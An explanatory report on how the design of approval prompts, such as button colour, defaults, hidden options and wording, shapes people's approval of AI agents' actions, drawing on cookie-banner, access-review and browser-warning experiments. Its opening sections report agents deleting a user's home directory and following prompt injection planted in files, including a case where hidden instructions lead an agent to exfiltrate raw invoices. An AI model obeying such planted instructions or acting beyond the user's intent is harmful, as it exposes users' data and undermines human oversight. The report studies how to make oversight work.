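# How the styling of approval prompts affects human approval of AI agents' actions

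## What is an approval prompt, and which parts of it can be restyled?

An approval prompt asks a person, the *reviewer*, to allow or refuse an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. It is usually a small box on the screen with a line or two of text and a pair of buttons. The *deployer*, the organisation that builds the agent into its own product or workplace, can usually change how the box looks without changing the action. For example, it can enlarge one button or move the other into a menu. It matters whether these changes sway the reviewer, because the prompt is often the last point at which anyone can stop a mistake.

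### Why agents stop and ask

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, with other software so that the model can operate external tools. These tools might be an email account, a web browser or the files on a laptop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents work in a loop. The user sets a task, and the model writes a request to use a tool. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in one session. An approval prompt appears before a request is carried out, and the harness holds the request until a person answers.

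Harnesses pause for approval because models make mistakes and because outsiders can trick them. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 130 of them, the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the tilde is also shorthand for that directory. In 21 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection.

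The reviewer is there to supply intent and facts that the model may lack. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a user's intent can only come from the user, and that instructions often leave out the facts that settle a case. No model can tell from "send the customer his quote" that the manager withdrew the quote this morning. So the reviewer has a fairly narrow job, which is to compare one proposed action with what they want and approve or refuse it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a person should always be able to refuse a tool request, but developers may design the interface however they like.

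Such prompts are common. Wang and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus, and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. The 21 are widely used products, not a random sample, and documentation is a poor guide to how often prompts appear. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents by hand in May and June 2026, and four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser and offered no way to set permissions for it.

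The April count is already out of date, because Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August an automated check would replace most prompts by default in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Copilot sessions in Microsoft's VS Code still use manual approval by default, according to the editor's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

### The parts of a prompt

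Suppose Ruth works at a boiler repair firm and asks the agent in its office software to send a customer, Martin Hale, the quote he wanted. The agent finds a file, drafts an email and stops. A box appears with the title "Send this email?" and the line "Sends quote-0417.pdf to Martin Hale." beneath it. A collapsed panel marked "Details" contains his full address, the subject line and the message. At the bottom are a blue "Allow" button and a grey "Cancel" button, next to a small menu set to "This time only". A cross in the corner closes the box.

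Real products work much like this. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review, because such actions can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that, by default, Claude needs approval to write or delete messages in Gmail but not to read them.

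The title and the line below it are the *description of the action*. Someone other than the company that made the agent may write that line. For example, Microsoft lets developers of plug-ins for its Copilot assistant supply their own text.

The *evidence* is whatever lets Ruth check the description, here the address, the message and the attachment. Products vary widely in how much evidence they show. Wang and colleagues found prompts that amounted to "Allow this action?" with no context, prompts that showed the raw text of a computer command, and prompts that showed every proposed change to a file. Prompts for file edits and whole plans tended to show more evidence. Prompts for a single command, which people see most often, showed the least.

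Next, the prompt gives the reviewer at least two *answers* to choose from. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, adds a third, which lets the reviewer edit the action before approving it, so Ruth could correct a wrong address without refusing the email. ChatGPT's approval card can offer up to four: deny, allow once, allow this and future low-risk actions, or always allow.

*"Always allow"* turns one decision into many. If Ruth picks it, she might be approving further emails to Mr Hale or every email the agent will ever write. In VS Code, approving the opening words of a command also covers that command with different details added, whereas approving a website covers only the exact host shown. Wang and colleagues found that the most common set of answers in production was a yes-or-no choice with some way to remember the answer, and they note that every click widens what the agent may do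 without asking. By default, Microsoft's Copilot normally offers "always allow" for requests that fetch data but not for requests that create, change or delete it. Developers can reverse either setting.

Designers can also change the *keyboard shortcut*. In Cursor, pressing Enter approves a terminal command. In 2026, a user complained in the forum thread *Enter key does not accept MCP tool call approval requests* that Enter did not approve calls to outside tools. Staff replied first that this had not been implemented yet, and later that it should now work. By contrast, Amazon Web Services' *User authorized actions* (Cloudscape Design System, 2025) advises designers not to preselect the approve button or place the keyboard focus on it for risky operations, because a stray Enter could confirm something the user never intended.

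The last option is *closing the box*. For requests that ask the user for input, the Model Context Protocol (2025) distinguishes accepting, declining and cancelling, where cancelling includes closing the window, clicking outside it and pressing Escape. This distinction is worth keeping for approvals too, because Ruth may have closed the box to answer the phone. If the software records that as a refusal, the firm's reviewers will look more sceptical in its logs than they are. If it treats the closed box as consent, the agent will send the email without anyone's agreement. Under the Amazon guidance, a request that nobody answers expires, and the agent reports that nothing ran.

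### Styling and information

Styling is everything about a prompt's presentation that can change while the action and the available answers stay the same. Ruth's prompt already has some styling.

*Emphasis* makes one answer stand out by colour, contrast, size or position, as with the blue "Allow" beside the grey "Cancel". Both buttons work equally well, but people notice the blue one first.

A *default* is the answer that the software preselects, or that takes effect if the person does nothing. One prompt can have two conflicting defaults. If Enter triggers "Allow" but an unanswered request expires, someone who hurriedly presses Enter approves the action, while someone who is away from the computer refuses it by default. VS Code makes "Allow Once" the default action for terminal commands, which favours approval, but only the narrowest kind.

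*Obstruction* means making one answer take more clicks or more searching than the other. The boiler firm could replace "Cancel" with "More options" and move the option to refuse to a second screen. Obstruction can also slow approval. VS Code keeps its broader grants in a dropdown. Under the Cloudscape Design System guidance, a reviewer must type a confirmation before permanently deleting a single resource.

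*Wording* is harder to define. "Send Mr Hale his quote" and "Send a company file outside the organisation" can both accurately describe the same email but feel different to read. Button labels raise the issue too. "Cancel" might mean "don't send this" or "abandon the whole task", and a reviewer who isn't sure which may prefer a button with a clear meaning.

Styling differs from *information*. Ruth still has everything she needs when the refuse button is grey, but if the prompt omits the recipient's address, she can't tell that the agent has picked the wrong Martin Hale, however carefully she looks. As a rough test, a change is styling if a patient reviewer could still reach the right answer from what the prompt makes available. The folded panel is hard to classify. Folding it counts as styling by this test because its contents are one click away, but for a reviewer who never opens it, the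 effect is the same as leaving out the address.

Many actual failures come from the information in a prompt rather than its styling. Zhong and colleagues traced 31 of their 290 reports to uninformative approval requests. For example, a prompt to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give a subtler case. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file is forbidden because of what the agent copied into it several steps earlier. An ordinary prompt doesn't show this, so restyling its buttons would not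 help.

### Why the approval rate reveals so little

The approval rate is the easiest figure for a deployer to collect, but on its own it is nearly useless as a measure of oversight. Suppose the boiler firm's agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and Ruth and her colleague Colin each review them all. Each approves 970, or 97%, the same share Anthropic reports for Claude Code.

| | Ruth | Colin |
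|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved (of 980) | 968 | 951 |
| Harmful requests approved (of 20) | 2 | 19 |
| Overall approval rate | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Unsafe approval rate | 10% | 95% |

Ruth stopped 18 of the 20 harmful requests and Colin stopped one. Colin could have done about as well without reading anything, since refusing 3% of requests at random would stop 0.6 of the harmful ones on average. The overall approval rate can hardly show this difference, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the requests and someone who didn't review them at all could approve all of them.

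The last two rows of the table show the most important measures. The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that reviewers approve, and the *legitimate approval rate* is the share of harmless, wanted requests that they approve. Hossain and colleagues report both because an interface can lower the unsafe approval rate simply by making people refuse everything. Calculating either rate requires knowing which requests were harmful. Logs of everyday decisions don't normally record that, so experimenters write the harmful requests themselves.

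Hossain and colleagues tested four approval interfaces with 80 volunteers, each of whom used one interface to answer 12 requests, half of them harmful. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the tool request lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth interface rearranged the same facts as the third, with a single statement of the combined effect just above the buttons, and people approved 24.2%. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8% across the four interfaces. Adding information therefore accounts for most of the fall in approvals of harmful requests, 22.5 points out of 30.8.

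A *percentage point* is the unit for the difference between two percentages, so a drop from 55.0% to 24.2% is 30.8 percentage points. An *odds ratio* is one set of odds divided by another, where the odds here are approvals divided by refusals. The short description had 66 approvals and 54 refusals, which gives odds of 1.22. The fourth interface had 29 approvals and 91 refusals, which gives odds of 0.32. Dividing the second odds by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.26. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

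Hossain and colleagues report that, after statistical adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the final rearrangement, with an odds ratio of 0.61. But the study had only 20 people per interface, and the plausible range for the odds ratio runs from 0.29 to 1.27. That range includes 1, which means no difference, so the rearrangement may have had no effect. The practical meaning of an odds ratio also depends on the starting rate. Halving the odds of approval lowers an unsafe approval rate of 50% to 33%, but lowers a rate of 4% only to about 2%.

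## How far do button colour, prominence and defaults shift consent to cookies?

Of the prompts that resemble approval prompts, cookie banners have been tested the most. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that advertisers can recognise the same person elsewhere. European law generally requires sites to ask before storing cookies they don't strictly need. Like Ruth's box, the banner interrupts someone who wants to get on with something else, and it usually has a button that agrees and closes the box. Many sites earn money when people agree, so they have a motive to design the banner to encourage agreement. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,000 banners from popular European sites and found that 57.4% steered visitors towards accepting. Typical methods were a coloured accept button, pre-ticked boxes, and settings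 behind a hard-to-see link.

Several teams have tested these methods by showing people randomly chosen versions of a banner. Their experiments measure how much styling changes people's choices, but they can't measure how often it leads people into mistakes, because the experimenters don't know which choice is right for each person. Someone who accepts tracking may want relevant adverts or may not care. The experiments therefore have no equivalent of the unsafe approval rate, and a ten-point rise in acceptance could come from people making mistakes or from people who were nearly indifferent.

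### Hiding an answer

The best evidence from ordinary web use comes from Farronato, Fradkin and Lin's *Designing Consent* (2025). They recruited Americans through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. When a participant reached a new site, the extension could cover the page with a banner chosen at random from six designs. It tried to pass the person's answer on to the site, so the choice had real consequences. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The main sample was 563 people, who made 11,075 choices on the assigned sites and 12,610 in their own browsing.

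The neutral design listed "Cookie Settings" first, then "accept all", then "reject all", and highlighted none of them. A second design left out the reject button, so anyone who wanted to refuse had to open the settings page. A third left out the accept button instead. Two more designs showed all three buttons, one with accept at the top and the other with reject at the top. The last put accept at the top and greyed out the others. Every banner also had an X in the corner.

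Adding the estimated effects to the results for the neutral design gives roughly these shares for people's own browsing:

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Accept some | Close with the X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 3% | 22% |
| Reject hidden | 66% | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| Accept hidden | 18% | 23% | 7% | 52% |

Hiding the reject button cut refusals by 9.4 percentage points in ordinary browsing. On the assigned sites, it cut them by 17.8 points, from 24% of choices under the neutral design to about 6%, a drop of roughly three-quarters. The introduction to the October 2025 paper wrongly prints these reductions as "17.8%" and "9.4%", although the paper's results table shows that they are percentage points. The January 2026 version, Lin's *Designing Consent* (2026), gives the units correctly.

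When a banner hid the reject button in ordinary browsing, most people who would have rejected cookies did not accept them instead. The design that hid the button also moved "accept all" to the top, so Farronato and colleagues separated the two effects statistically. Hiding the button raised acceptance by 6.3 points on the assigned sites but by only 1.7 points in ordinary browsing, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while closing the banner rose by 6.0 points. The shift to closing the banner was larger when the accept button disappeared. Acceptance fell by 43 points in ordinary browsing, and about three-quarters of the people who would have accepted closed the banner, while only 15% switched to refusing.

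They also fitted a model to estimate how much hiding an answer on the settings page deters people from choosing it. In the model, each answer has a value *u* to the person, and the chance of picking it is exp(*u*) divided by the sum of exp(*u*) over all four answers (accept, reject, customise, close). Hiding an answer subtracts *C* from its value, which multiplies its odds against any answer still on the first screen by exp(−*C*). The estimates of *C* range from 1.66 to 2.90 for different types of user, so a hidden answer keeps between 6% and 19% of its former odds. That is a large drop, given that the settings page took only about four extra seconds to open and use and made refusing everything easy.

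*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports effects in the same direction from a smaller field experiment, which tested eight common designs on 40 participants. Putting more detailed controls on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points, while removing the opt-out button from that page raised it by 22 to 23, about three times the rise that Farronato and colleagues saw on their assigned sites. Part of the gap may be due to how few refusals there were to change in the Farronato study. In its American participants' ordinary browsing, only 14% of choices under the neutral banner were refusals, so acceptance couldn't have risen by 22 points even if every refusal had become an acceptance. The small sample in the 2020 experiment may also explain some of the gap, since an estimate from 40 people can easily be well off.

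In its first experiment, *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) found no detectable effect from any of three banner changes that favoured "Agree": preselecting it, making its button blue, and hiding the refusal behind "Manage options". The researchers told 228 people in Britain that they were rating the look of eight news websites, all of which were invented. Each site opened with a cookie banner, and the banners covered every combination of the three changes.

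Graßl and colleagues could not establish whether hiding the option to refuse increases consent. They estimated that it multiplied the odds of agreeing by 2.47, but the 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 18, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one. People agreed to 93.8% of the requests, and only 4.0% of participants ever changed their answer from one site to another, so there were few refusals left to prevent.

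Graßl and colleagues then showed the same sites to a second group of 255 people, with the changes favouring "Do Not Agree" instead. This time agreement was 53.2%. Hiding the agree button multiplied the odds of refusing by about 2.6, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 4.0. They suspect that people agree out of habit, in which case a push towards agreeing would have little effect.

Some of those refusals may have been accidents. When participants later saw screenshots of the banners, they misremembered 2.6% of their answers in the first experiment and 15.3% in the second. This could happen if people reached for their usual button and hit a different one, although the data can't prove it. Hiding "Allow" to protect reviewers could therefore fall short, because a refusal that the reviewer doesn't know about hardly reflects their judgement.

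Oddly, people in the first experiment felt slightly more in control of their data when "Manage options" replaced the refuse button, and the result was the same in the second experiment, when it replaced the agree button. Perhaps the label itself suggests control. Whatever the reason, asking people whether a prompt feels fair is a poor way to judge its fairness.

### What closing the box does

Closing was the second most common response to the neutral banner in ordinary browsing, at 22%, compared with 8% on the assigned sites. On most American websites, closing a banner accepts cookies. When Farronato and colleagues asked participants in a final survey what closing a banner does, 52.2% believed that it rejected cookies, 21.7% believed that it accepted them, and the rest weren't sure.

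This hidden default can matter more than anything on the screen. With the neutral banner, 61% accepted and 22% closed the box, so a site that treats closing as acceptance would track 83% of visits in full, and a site that treats it as refusal would track 61%. With the accept button hidden, the corresponding figures are 70% and 18%. In other words, a banner that looks very protective lowers full tracking by 13 points under one rule and by 43 under the other, and the visitor sees the same screen in both cases. (People might close the box less often if they knew the rule, so the real gap could be smaller.)

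People also closed banners more often as the week went on, by about two percentage points a day. Farronato and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants gradually lost interest in the study. A direct test found no evidence of banner fatigue. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see a banner at most once every 10 minutes or at most once every 60, and the two groups made similar choices. The test was fairly mild, though. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%, a small difference compared with the gap between an agent that asks for approval twice a day and one that asks 200 times.

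### Preselected answers

Utz and colleagues found the largest effect of preselection. Working with a German e-commerce site, they ran three experiments between November 2018 and March 2019 and recorded how 82,890 visitors responded to its cookie banners. The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, compared nine banners. Four of these had checkboxes for either categories of cookies, such as "Marketing", or individual companies, such as YouTube. The boxes were empty in two of the four banners and already ticked in the other two.

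When the boxes started ticked, around 30% of visitors on phones and tablets and 10% of those on computers accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes started empty. These percentages include the many visitors who ignored the banner, on a site where most people stayed for less than ten seconds. Among visitors who saw the category banner and made an all-or-nothing choice, 83.55% accepted everything when the boxes started ticked and 0.16% (2 of 1,239) did when they started empty.

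One shop's visitors could be unusual, so Utz and colleagues compared their results with logs from about 2,000 websites that used banners supplied by the company Cookiebot. Acceptance was 98.84% where the boxes started ticked and 5.59% where they started empty. The sites weren't randomly assigned a default, and owners who tick the boxes may differ in other ways from those who don't. Even so, a gap of 93 percentage points across about three million choices makes it unlikely that the German result was peculiar to one website.

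Whether the default alone caused this is less clear. With the boxes ticked, a visitor could accept everything in one click, but with them empty, the visitor had to tick each box first, which few people would do in order to be tracked. The change therefore altered the effort required as well as the default. Graßl and colleagues came closer to testing a default alone, because their banners preselected one of only two answers. Preselecting "Agree" had no detectable effect on people who already agreed almost every time, but preselecting "Do Not Agree" roughly doubled the odds of refusing. For someone with a 50% chance of refusing, that would raise the chance to about 68%. This is a large effect, but much smaller than the one in Germany.

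In the German data, refusing on the banners with ticked boxes took five or six more clicks than on a banner with a plain "Decline" button, yet Utz and colleagues report similar refusal rates. In the American experiment, moving the refusal option to a second page cut refusals by about two-thirds or more. People who want to refuse may put up with some extra work when they can see how to do it, but give up when they can't see the option. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied visibility and effort separately. If it is right, a "Cancel" button that Ruth has to press twice would prevent fewer refusals than one inside a menu.

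### Colour, order and position

The studies seem to disagree most about colour. Utz and colleagues conclude that nudging people, by highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance, substantially affects whether they accept. Graßl and colleagues found no effect of a blue button in either of their experiments, and Farronato and colleagues found almost no effect from greying out the alternatives.

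| Change | Utz and colleagues | Nouwens and colleagues | Graßl and colleagues | Farronato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Bright button instead of a text link: clicks up 11.6 points on mobile devices, 5.8 on computers | Not reported | No detectable effect in either direction | Acceptance up 1.5 points on assigned sites, down 0.7 in own browsing; neither clearly different from zero |
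| Order | Not tested | Not reported | Not tested | Accept first: acceptance up 2.0 points on assigned sites (not clearly different from zero), 3.8 in own browsing |
| Preselection | Full acceptance by about 30% (mobile) and 10% (computers), against under 0.1% | Not reported | No detectable effect towards agreeing; odds of refusing doubled | Not tested |
| Hidden answer | Not tested | No first-page opt-out: consent up 22–23 points | No detectable effect towards agreeing; odds of refusing up 2.6 times | Reject hidden: refusals down 17.8 and 9.4 points. Accept hidden: acceptance down 46 and 43 points |

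Much of the conflict disappears once colour is separated from other design features. The German study's main result combines highlighted buttons with ticked boxes, and the ticked boxes had the most pronounced effect. Its clearest figures for highlighting come from a banner with only one answer, "Accept". When this was a highlighted button, 50.8% of mobile visitors and 26.9% of computer users clicked it, compared with 39.2% and 21.1% when it was a text link. But a link differs from a button in shape as well as colour, and these visitors had no other answer to choose. The comparison therefore shows that people click a button more readily than a link, but not whether colour makes them prefer one answer to another.

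The same experiment did test colour cleanly, using a banner whose "Accept" and "Decline" buttons either matched or had only "Accept" in a contrasting colour. Farronato and colleagues cite this German study and a 2024 experiment by Omar Vásquez Duque as finding that this kind of emphasis has a minimal effect. The German study is therefore probably evidence that colour alone does little to change which of two otherwise equal buttons people choose.

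Their own greyed-out design bundled two changes as well, since it also put "accept all" at the top. Compared with the neutral banner, it raised acceptance by 3.5 points on the assigned sites and 3.1 in ordinary browsing. Moving the button to the top without any change of colour raised it by 2.0 and 3.8. The colour therefore added 1.5 points in one setting and took away 0.7 in the other. (The "3.8%" for reordering and "less than 2%" for greying out in the October paper's introduction are percentage points too.)

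These null results could simply reflect small samples. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites Nataliia Bielova's warning, in a 2022 survey, that many cookie-banner experiments have few participants, who have also learned to click "accept" because so many banners offer no real choice. To avoid these problems, the paper calculates how much each button on a real banner stands out, without using participants. That may be a good way to detect emphasis, but it doesn't measure how the emphasis affects people.

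The warning applies to Graßl and colleagues' first experiment. Their estimate for a blue "Agree" button ranges from about a quarter of the original odds to seven times the original odds, so the test reveals almost nothing about colour. Their second experiment was much more precise: a blue "Do Not Agree" button multiplied the odds of agreeing by 1.06, with a range of 0.81 to 1.40. If about half of people would have agreed anyway, that range allows a fall of up to about five points or a rise of up to about eight, but not a shift of 20. Farronato and colleagues' data are more precise still. Their standard errors imply that greying out the other buttons in ordinary browsing did something between lowering acceptance by about three points and raising it by about one and a half. This is evidence that the effect was small, whereas the first British experiment only failed to find an effect.

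Artificial websites are also a weak explanation for the small effect of colour. Graßl and colleagues used invented sites that vanished after three seconds, so participants may have paid little attention to the banners. But Farronato and colleagues observed the same people on assigned sites and in their normal browsing, and colour had little effect in either setting. If anything, visual changes had less effect on the assigned sites, since putting "accept all" first had a clear effect only in normal browsing. Most of the extra acceptances there seem to have come from people who would otherwise have closed the banner. The researchers suggest that people pay less attention to cookies when they are busy with something else. A reviewer with a backlog of work is in a similar position, so a laboratory test of an approval prompt may also miss small effects of layout.

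Nationality is harder to rule out. The German study used one website, the British study recruited only people living in Britain, and the American participants were less used to banners than Europeans are. Lin's January version adds a survey of 320 of the original participants, 471 other Americans and 471 people in the European Union. The groups had similar attitudes to privacy and similar preferences between banners. Respondents rated the importance of online privacy at an average of 4.38 out of 5. These results make it less likely that the Americans had unusual preferences. But the survey did not randomise colours, so it doesn't show whether Germans and Americans would react in the same way to a blue button.

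The direction of the push may matter more than any of these. The American study tested colour only in favour of "accept", the answer most people gave anyway. In an online experiment with 3,947 people in France, Bielova and colleagues found that highlighting the *refuse* button had a substantial effect (*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, 2024). Refusals had plenty of room to rise, since 83% of participants accepted everything when the design didn't steer them, according to Farronato and colleagues. This result contradicts the second British experiment, which also coloured the refuse button and found no effect. The French sample was about 15 times as large, but size alone can't explain the disagreement, because the British range already excludes a big effect. For now, the claim that colour barely matters is well supported for pushes towards the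 usual answer but open to dispute for pushes away from it.

Position, another kind of prominence, had a large effect on whether people responded to the banner at all. In the German team's first experiment, with 14,135 visitors, 37.1% interacted with a banner in the bottom-left corner, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. The researchers think the corner banner was more likely to cover what people were trying to read. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked a banner said they did so because it was distracting them. An approval prompt usually holds up the agent until someone answers, so a deployer has less to gain from moving it. The reason people gave for clicking is more worrying, because a reviewer might also click just to get the prompt out of the way.

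Wording had less influence than position. In the third German experiment, banners that mentioned "cookies" drew slightly more responses than banners that mentioned "your data", but fewer visitors allowed cookies. A link to the privacy policy did not significantly affect whether people responded.

### Asking once instead of on every site

Even a neutral banner takes time. Participants in the American study spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner in ordinary browsing and visited about 53 different sites in a week. If every site showed a banner and an hour were worth $36, the average American wage, the banners would cost each person about $4 a week. Farronato and colleagues therefore compared better banners with a single browser setting that applies the user's choice to every site in advance.

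They used their model to sort people into three types. About 45% were "acceptors", who usually wanted to share data, 18% were "rejectors", who strongly disliked sharing it, and 37% were "discerners", who fell in between and were more willing to customise. They then estimated the benefit to each type, in dollars a week, under different rules. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows can be interpreted.

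| Rule | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject hidden, closing accepts (usual in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing rejects | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts and everyone knows it | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
| One choice for the whole browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

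Replacing the usual American banner with a neutral one is worth about $0.60 a week. Moving from the best banner in the table to a single browser-level choice is worth a further $3.70, mostly because people no longer spend time on banners. When asked directly, 62.4% of participants preferred a browser-level tool and 13.4% preferred to answer site by site.

The paper calls the neutral banner that accepts on closing "optimal", but it beats the version that rejects on closing by only seven cents a week on average, and it costs the rejectors about a dollar. The ranking also assumes that what people choose on a neutral banner is what they really want, which many privacy campaigners would dispute. The description of the model gives the share of participants who believed closing meant accepting as 52% and the share who believed it meant rejecting as 22%, the reverse of the survey results. The January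 version repeats this error. It is probably only a slip in the text, because the discussion of the results uses the correct beliefs. If the calculation also had the numbers reversed, the comparisons between closing rules would need redoing.

The advantage of the browser-level choice is much more robust. Lin calculates that the neutral banner would do as well only if people valued their time at just $3.10 an hour, or if a banner took just 0.64 seconds.

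For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of that browser setting is "always allow", but the argument for it only partly applies. A single answer works for cookies because people mostly want the same thing on every site. With neutral banners, only 30.8% of participants ever varied their answer between sites, and differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between sites. Ruth, by contrast, wants nearly all of the agent's emails to go out but needs the prompt to catch the few she doesn't want sent. "Always allow" would save her as much time per prompt as the browser setting saves someone browsing the web, but it would also send the quote to the wrong Martin Hale.

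## Do the same effects appear when people judge security risks?

Security decisions often have a right answer, unlike cookie choices. A researcher can therefore plant a request that people should refuse, count how many approve it, and check whether a new design reduces those approvals without also reducing approvals of harmless requests.

### Preselected answers in an access review

Companies give staff access to files and programs, and often leave it in place after they stop needing it. In an *access review*, a manager goes through a list of these access rights and keeps or removes each one. This is a lot like answering approval prompts, because the list is long and most items on it are fine. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, interviewed ten specialists, whose average estimate was that 22.8% of access rights in medium-sized and large organisations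 are excessive. Yet in a real case the paper cites, reviewers removed only 1.2%.

The researchers then asked 102 people at a German university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to play the head of a marketing department. A one-page document explained what the department's three teams did and what they needed (the graphic designers, for example, needed a Photoshop licence). Each participant reviewed the same 160 access rights, 80 of them needed and 80 excessive. The document contained enough information to decide every case, though doing so took some thought. The software preselected "accept" for 34 participants, "reject" for another 34 and nothing for the rest.

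| | Nothing preselected | Accept preselected | Reject preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights accepted | 57.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
| Excessive rights, as a share of rights kept | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Needed rights, as a share of rights withheld | 2.6% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.9% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Excessive rights accepted (calculated) | 25% | 26% | 20% |
| Needed rights accepted (calculated) | 90% | 91% | 84% |
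| Correct decisions out of 160 (calculated) | 132 | 132 | 131 |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of needed rights that staff end up with and the share of unneeded rights that they end up without. It looks high here partly because it includes 232 unneeded rights that staff never had and nobody reviewed. It was already 87.2% before the review began.

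The three calculated rows leave out those 232 rights. If a reviewer keeps *K* of the 80 excessive rights and removes *W* of the 80 needed ones, the number of removals is *R* = 80 − *K* + *W*. Balanced accuracy is ½[(80 − *W*)/80 + (312 − *K*)/312], where 312 is the 80 excessive rights plus the other 232. Baumer and colleagues give the average *R* and the average balanced accuracy for each group, which together determine the average *K* and *W*.

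Preselecting "reject" led reviewers to keep between four and five fewer excessive rights, on average, but also to remove about five more needed ones, so the number of correct decisions stayed almost exactly the same. Counting each kept right as an approval, the unsafe approval rate fell from 25% to 20% and the legitimate approval rate from 90% to 84%.

Baumer and colleagues write that the reject group removed fewer excessive rights than the group with nothing preselected, but their averages imply that it removed more, about 64 against 60. They base their claim on the percentage of each person's kept rights that were excessive, averaged across people, so a few erratic reviewers can shift the result. For instance, one person in the reject group rejected everything. Without that person, the group would have accepted about 86% of needed rights.

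The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. The number of removals differed (p = 0.039, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 4% of the time). Balanced accuracy and the two reported error rates did not differ significantly, but the experiment could have missed smaller differences. With 34 people per group, it had a 95% chance of detecting a large effect, 60% for a medium one and only 13% for a small one.

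Preselection did make the job feel easier. Reviewers finished 24% sooner with "accept" preselected and 16% sooner with "reject", although time is not among the differences that the paper reports as significant. Ratings of mental demand and frustration did differ significantly, and were lowest in the reject group, even though its decisions were no more accurate. (Individuals did know roughly how well they had done: their ratings of their own performance correlated with their balanced accuracy at 0.61.)

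Here, as in the British cookie experiments, preselection had a detectable effect only when it favoured refusal. Preselecting "reject" multiplied the odds of refusing by about 1.3, a smaller effect than in the cookie experiments. The difference makes some sense, because the students had a document that gave the right answer.

A preselected answer can help when it is right. Each preselection in the experiment was correct for half of the rights, so Baumer and colleagues regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was correct. Reviewers accepted 20% of excessive rights and 91% of needed ones when it was correct, compared with 26% and 84% when it was wrong (percentages calculated from the paper's figures). A deployer whose software could spot risky requests might therefore gain from preselecting "reject" for those alone. The preselection would then be information about the request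 as well as styling. Reviewers might also rely on it more if it were usually right, which several of the ten specialists worried about.

Real reviewers may respond differently from these students, whose mistaken removals would not annoy any colleagues. Half of the rights in the experiment were excessive, a far higher share than the specialists expect in practice. A manager who normally removes 1.2% of rights also has much more room to remove more than a student who already removes 42%.

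### Protective styling in browser warnings

Browser makers have tested protective styling on far more people. Browsers show malware and phishing warnings when someone tries to open a site on a list of dangerous ones. The list is almost always right, so continuing is nearly always a mistake, and the share of people who continue (the *click-through rate*) approximates an unsafe approval rate. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the real site. It is harder to judge because the cause could be someone intercepting the traffic or just a server that the site's owner set up badly.

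In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome, 9.1% and 18.0% of phishing warnings, and 33.0% and 70.2% of SSL warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found higher rates than Firefox's for similar SSL warnings, with 55% to 80% of participants clicking through. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them.

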